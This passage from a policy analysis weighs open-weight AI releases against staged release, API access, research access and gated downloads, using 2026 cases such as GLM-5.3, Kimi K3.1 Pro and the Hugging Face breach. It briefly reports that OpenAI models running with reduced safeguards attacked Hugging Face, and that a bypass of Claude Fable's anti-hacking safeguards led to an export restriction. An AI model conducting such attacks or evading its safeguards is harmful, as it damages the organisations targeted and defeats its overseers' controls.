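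A short gap between closed and open models weakens the case for restraint by any one company, because that restraint now keeps an ability out of public hands for only perhaps half a year. The delay may still help a good deal, but only if defenders use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find. A short gap is also bad for NTIA's plan, because four to seven months is not long to test a closed model, agree that it has crossed a threshold and bring in a rule. The agency's own report came out nine months after the executive order that requested it.

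An American rule would not bind anyone else. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NTIA to consider whether similar models would be available from sources beyond the government's control. It raised the possibility of acting through the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials and technology for chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member, and an agreement that left out Chinese laboratories would not cover the leading open models.

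### The dispute over GLM-5.3

These arguments apply to Anthropic's September 2026 warning about GLM-5.3. Anthropic pointed out that anyone can download and modify the model, which distinguishes it from closed models but not from earlier open ones. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already public, so the marginal risk of GLM-5.3 is whatever it lets attackers do that they could not do with those two. The warning is serious if GLM-5.3 is much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but if it is only slightly better, most of the danger existed before Z.ai published it.

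Defenders of open weights can cite the open model that helped Hugging Face's staff after the July attack, and Lambert's view that the patching system may be keeping up. Elizabeth Seger's point about the concentration of power is a reason to accept some risk from open models, but it doesn't establish how large the risk from GLM-5.3 is.

Both companies have money at stake. Anthropic loses customers when a free model is good enough, and Z.ai attracts them by giving its weights away. The AI Security Institute sells no models, which makes its estimate more useful here than either company's claims. But it measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, and we can't infer from a small gap in ability how many more attacks will succeed because the weights are public.

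## How much of the benefit staged release and structured access keep

The earlier example assumed that an API with extra access for researchers would keep 80 of the 100 units of benefit. Whether that is realistic depends on what the alternatives to open weights provide in practice.

### Staged release

Seger and colleagues describe a staged release in which the developer first puts a small version of the model behind an API. The developer watches how people use and misuse that version, adds any safeguards that turn out to be missing, and offers a larger version if that seems safe. It can stop at any stage. The process also helps the developer decide whether to publish the weights. If it had to add many safeguards along the way, publishing would be unwise, because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards.

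The best-known case is OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, though it did not follow this process exactly. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters and held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it worried people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Each version was a public download, so OpenAI could stop the rollout but not reverse it. In the meantime, it gave research institutions access to study the model's biases and ways of detecting its text.

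Everyone else had to wait nine months for OpenAI to release the full GPT-2 model. But in August 2019, more than two months before that release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica.

Seger and colleagues admit that staged release delays the benefits and lets competitors take market share, unless regulation requires the whole industry to do it. This drawback has grown because open models now trail closed ones by only months, and a schedule as slow as GPT-2's could outlast the developer's lead.

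Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 was much faster. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* offered the model through the company's apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot published them on 4 November. Twelve days is not long to watch for misuse, and Moonshot had committed to publishing the weights before it could see how customers used the model.

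Moonshot's other precaution was to remove material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore took away about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

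Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its count DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. This is marginal-risk reasoning, and its weakness is that each developer can justify its own release by pointing to the last one. Still, users got a model they could download, and it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Filtering training data this way gives up far less of the benefit than withholding the weights, but Moonshot's result suggests that it may not remove much of the danger.

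### APIs and plugins

Any customer the provider accepts can use an ordinary API, and the provider keeps the filters and account bans it would lose if customers could download the model. Toby Shevlane, who set out the idea of structured access in *Structured access* (2022), also proposed usage quotas, partly to stop customers from training a copy of the model on its outputs.

Customers can also fine-tune some hosted models by uploading examples of the behaviour they want, which the provider can check. They then use the fine-tuned model through the same API. This is enough for many products, but not when a product needs a change that the provider forbids or doesn't support, or when the customer must keep its data on its own premises.

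Plugins connect a model to other services, such as a shop's stock list or a booking system. Seger and colleagues suggest that plugin builders submit their work to the model's developer or an outside auditor for review before publishing it. The public could then keep inventing uses for the model while reviewers check them for danger. But a plugin doesn't change the model itself, so it can't replace fine-tuning. A developer that reviews plugins could also reject one that competes with its own products.

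### Access for researchers

Research APIs are meant to give trusted outsiders more access than customers get. Ben Bucknall and co-authors proposed them, and Seger and colleagues adopted the idea. The developer vets each researcher's application and grants permissions that suit the project, which might include freer fine-tuning or a view of the activity inside the network. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) adds the base model, which has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant, and older versions, which developers often withdraw. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the developer can end the access if a researcher abuses it.

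In principle this could preserve most safety research, including some work on models' inner workings, but developers have been slow to provide it. In 2023 Seger and colleagues described researcher access of this depth as "not yet fully realized". They cite a team that left OpenAI's InstructGPT out of a comparison with GPT-3 because it could not find out how the two families of models differed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise describes APIs as too shallow and inflexible for many kinds of research.

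The evidence from 2026 is not much better. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators still depend on the developer's discretion and often can only send prompts and read outputs. They also face very low request limits. Some providers update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, or switch to a weaker one without notice when demand is high.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies evaluators' access by how deeply they can reach into the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they get. It links these forms of access to the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories must give evaluators adequate resources. The Code may help people who test for dangerous abilities, but it would do less for an academic with an unusual idea and no contract with the developer.

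Even when a research API offers generous access, the developer decides who can use it. Seger and colleagues expect developers with too many applicants to favour people they know, or collaborators who support their market interests. They also warn of "independence by permissions", where academics do honest work but the developer's permissions determine which questions they can study. Researchers may not know what to ask for, since the developer has little reason to reveal everything it knows about its model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the related worry that access programmes could widen the gap between favoured institutions and the rest. As one remedy, Seger's team proposes an independent body to decide who gets access and how much.

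Safety bounties avoid the selection problem because anyone can report a fault and claim a reward. OpenAI's early trial with ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions with little publicity and $20,000 of API credit in prizes. OpenAI learned which attacks were most common but found few problems that its own testers had missed. It is unclear whether this was because the internal testers had been thorough, because the public could not find deeper faults without the weights, or because people did not try very hard for a share of $20,000.

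### Gated downloads

In a gated download, the recipient gets the weights and runs them on its own machines. Seger and colleagues propose that the developer first check and record the recipient's identity, funding, past activities and intended use of the model. Where possible, each copy would carry a unique fingerprint. Once the recipient has its copy, the developer has no more control over it than over a public download, though the fingerprint may show who leaked it.

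Vetting recipients did not stop LLaMA's weights from leaking. In 2023, files of model weights were usually under 256 gigabytes, small enough to share without a trace, and a single leak is enough to defeat the restrictions on access. Giving more people access therefore spreads the benefits but makes a leak more likely. For example, if each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and about 87% with 200.

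Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel take a later middle position that fits this limit in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). They would keep most models open. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Other researchers and developers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that gives them no access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to pay for and monitor all this. Their strictest tier is designed for scientists, so it is unclear whether a company with an ordinary commercial purpose would qualify.

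### A start-up with patient records

Suppose a start-up makes software that drafts medical notes, and its hospital contracts forbid it to send patient records to any other company. The start-up wants to use a new model that its developer considers too risky to publish.

A hosted API is no use to the start-up, because every request would send a record to the provider. Fine-tuning through the API would be worse, since it would mean uploading records in bulk. A research API has the same problem, and the start-up isn't doing research.

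A staged release might eventually serve the start-up. If the early stages are available only through an API, the start-up has to wait for the last stage, which may never come. If each stage is a download, as with GPT-2, it can start with a small version and upgrade later.

A gated download could work immediately if the developer approves the start-up's application. The start-up would then run the model on its own machines, where the records would stay. But if the start-up grows and 40 hospitals each want a copy in their own buildings, the developer has to vet all 40. If each holder, including the start-up, has an independent 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak rises from 1% to about 34%.

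The start-up can also use an older open model. GovAI's proposal would restrict only the most dangerous models, so the start-up would lose the difference between the new model and the best one already public. For drafting notes, that difference may be small.

### The defenders at Hugging Face

Hugging Face faced the same problem in practice when it investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code to a model. The filters on closed models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to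 an outside provider.

The account is credible, though it all comes from Hugging Face, whose business is open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, repeated it to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, added details in the *Financial Times* in September, according to a Chinese-language summary (鲍, in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*). In Wolf's version, the tool that failed was a commercial product built on Anthropic's Claude Code, and the replacement was Nvidia's adaptation of GLM-5.2. The accounts differ on the exact model, but in both, closed models' filters got in the way.

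Better structured access could have solved part of this. A provider could verify security teams in advance and loosen the filters for them. But the logs would still have gone to an outside company, and a team under attack has no time to apply for permission. A gated download would have solved both problems, but only if Hugging Face had already had one. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

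Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. GLM-5.2 was one of the strongest open models at the time, and a rule strict enough to keep its weights private would have kept Hugging Face from using it. But the attackers were OpenAI's own models, running with reduced safeguards for a test. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that many people feared worse attacks once open models become as capable. An unfiltered model like the one that helped the defenders in July could help attackers as easily.

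### Do most of the benefits survive?

Seger and colleagues claim only that the alternatives keep some of the benefits, and Shevlane's *Structured access* is similarly cautious. The stronger claim that most of the benefits survive is more plausible for some benefits than for others.

| Benefit of open weights | Closest alternative | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product building | API with fine-tuning and plugins | Most ordinary products | Changes the provider forbids or does not support |
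| Private local use | Gated download | Full use for approved recipients | Use by everyone else |
| Low cost | API | Use without buying hardware | Price competition between hosts of the same model |
| Safety research | Research API | Testing and, if the provider allows it, deeper study | Questions the provider won't permit |
| Independence from the provider | Gated download | A copy that keeps working | New versions, and the right to pass the model on |

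A staged release delays all five benefits. If it ends in a public download, the only permanent loss is what people would have gained during the delay.

Staged release and structured access preserve product building better than the other benefits of open weights. The many OpenRouter customers who use open models already reach them through an API. If the weights were private, these customers would have less choice and might pay higher prices, but they would not lose any control they now use.

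The effect on price is harder to judge. Before its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison notes that this matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Claude Opus 5.5. So a closed model can match an open one's launch price, but rival hosts can undercut the developer only if the model is open.

Of the benefits of open weights, staged release and structured access preserve independence the least, because only a copy of the weights protects customers from losing a model to something like June's export restriction on Claude Fable 5. According to Forlini, the government imposed that restriction, which also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5, after hearing of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against its use for hacking.

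Staged release and structured access therefore keep most of the benefit if we count users, since most users only need a cheap model that works. But "most" poorly describes what happens to hospitals, security teams and researchers who need control of the model itself. They depend on gated downloads and research APIs, and an estimate of 80 out of 100 assumes that developers will run both well on a large scale, which they have yet to show they can do.

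Özcan and colleagues also ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Staged release and structured access would keep very little of the benefit of such a model, and the case for withholding it would have to depend on how great the danger is.
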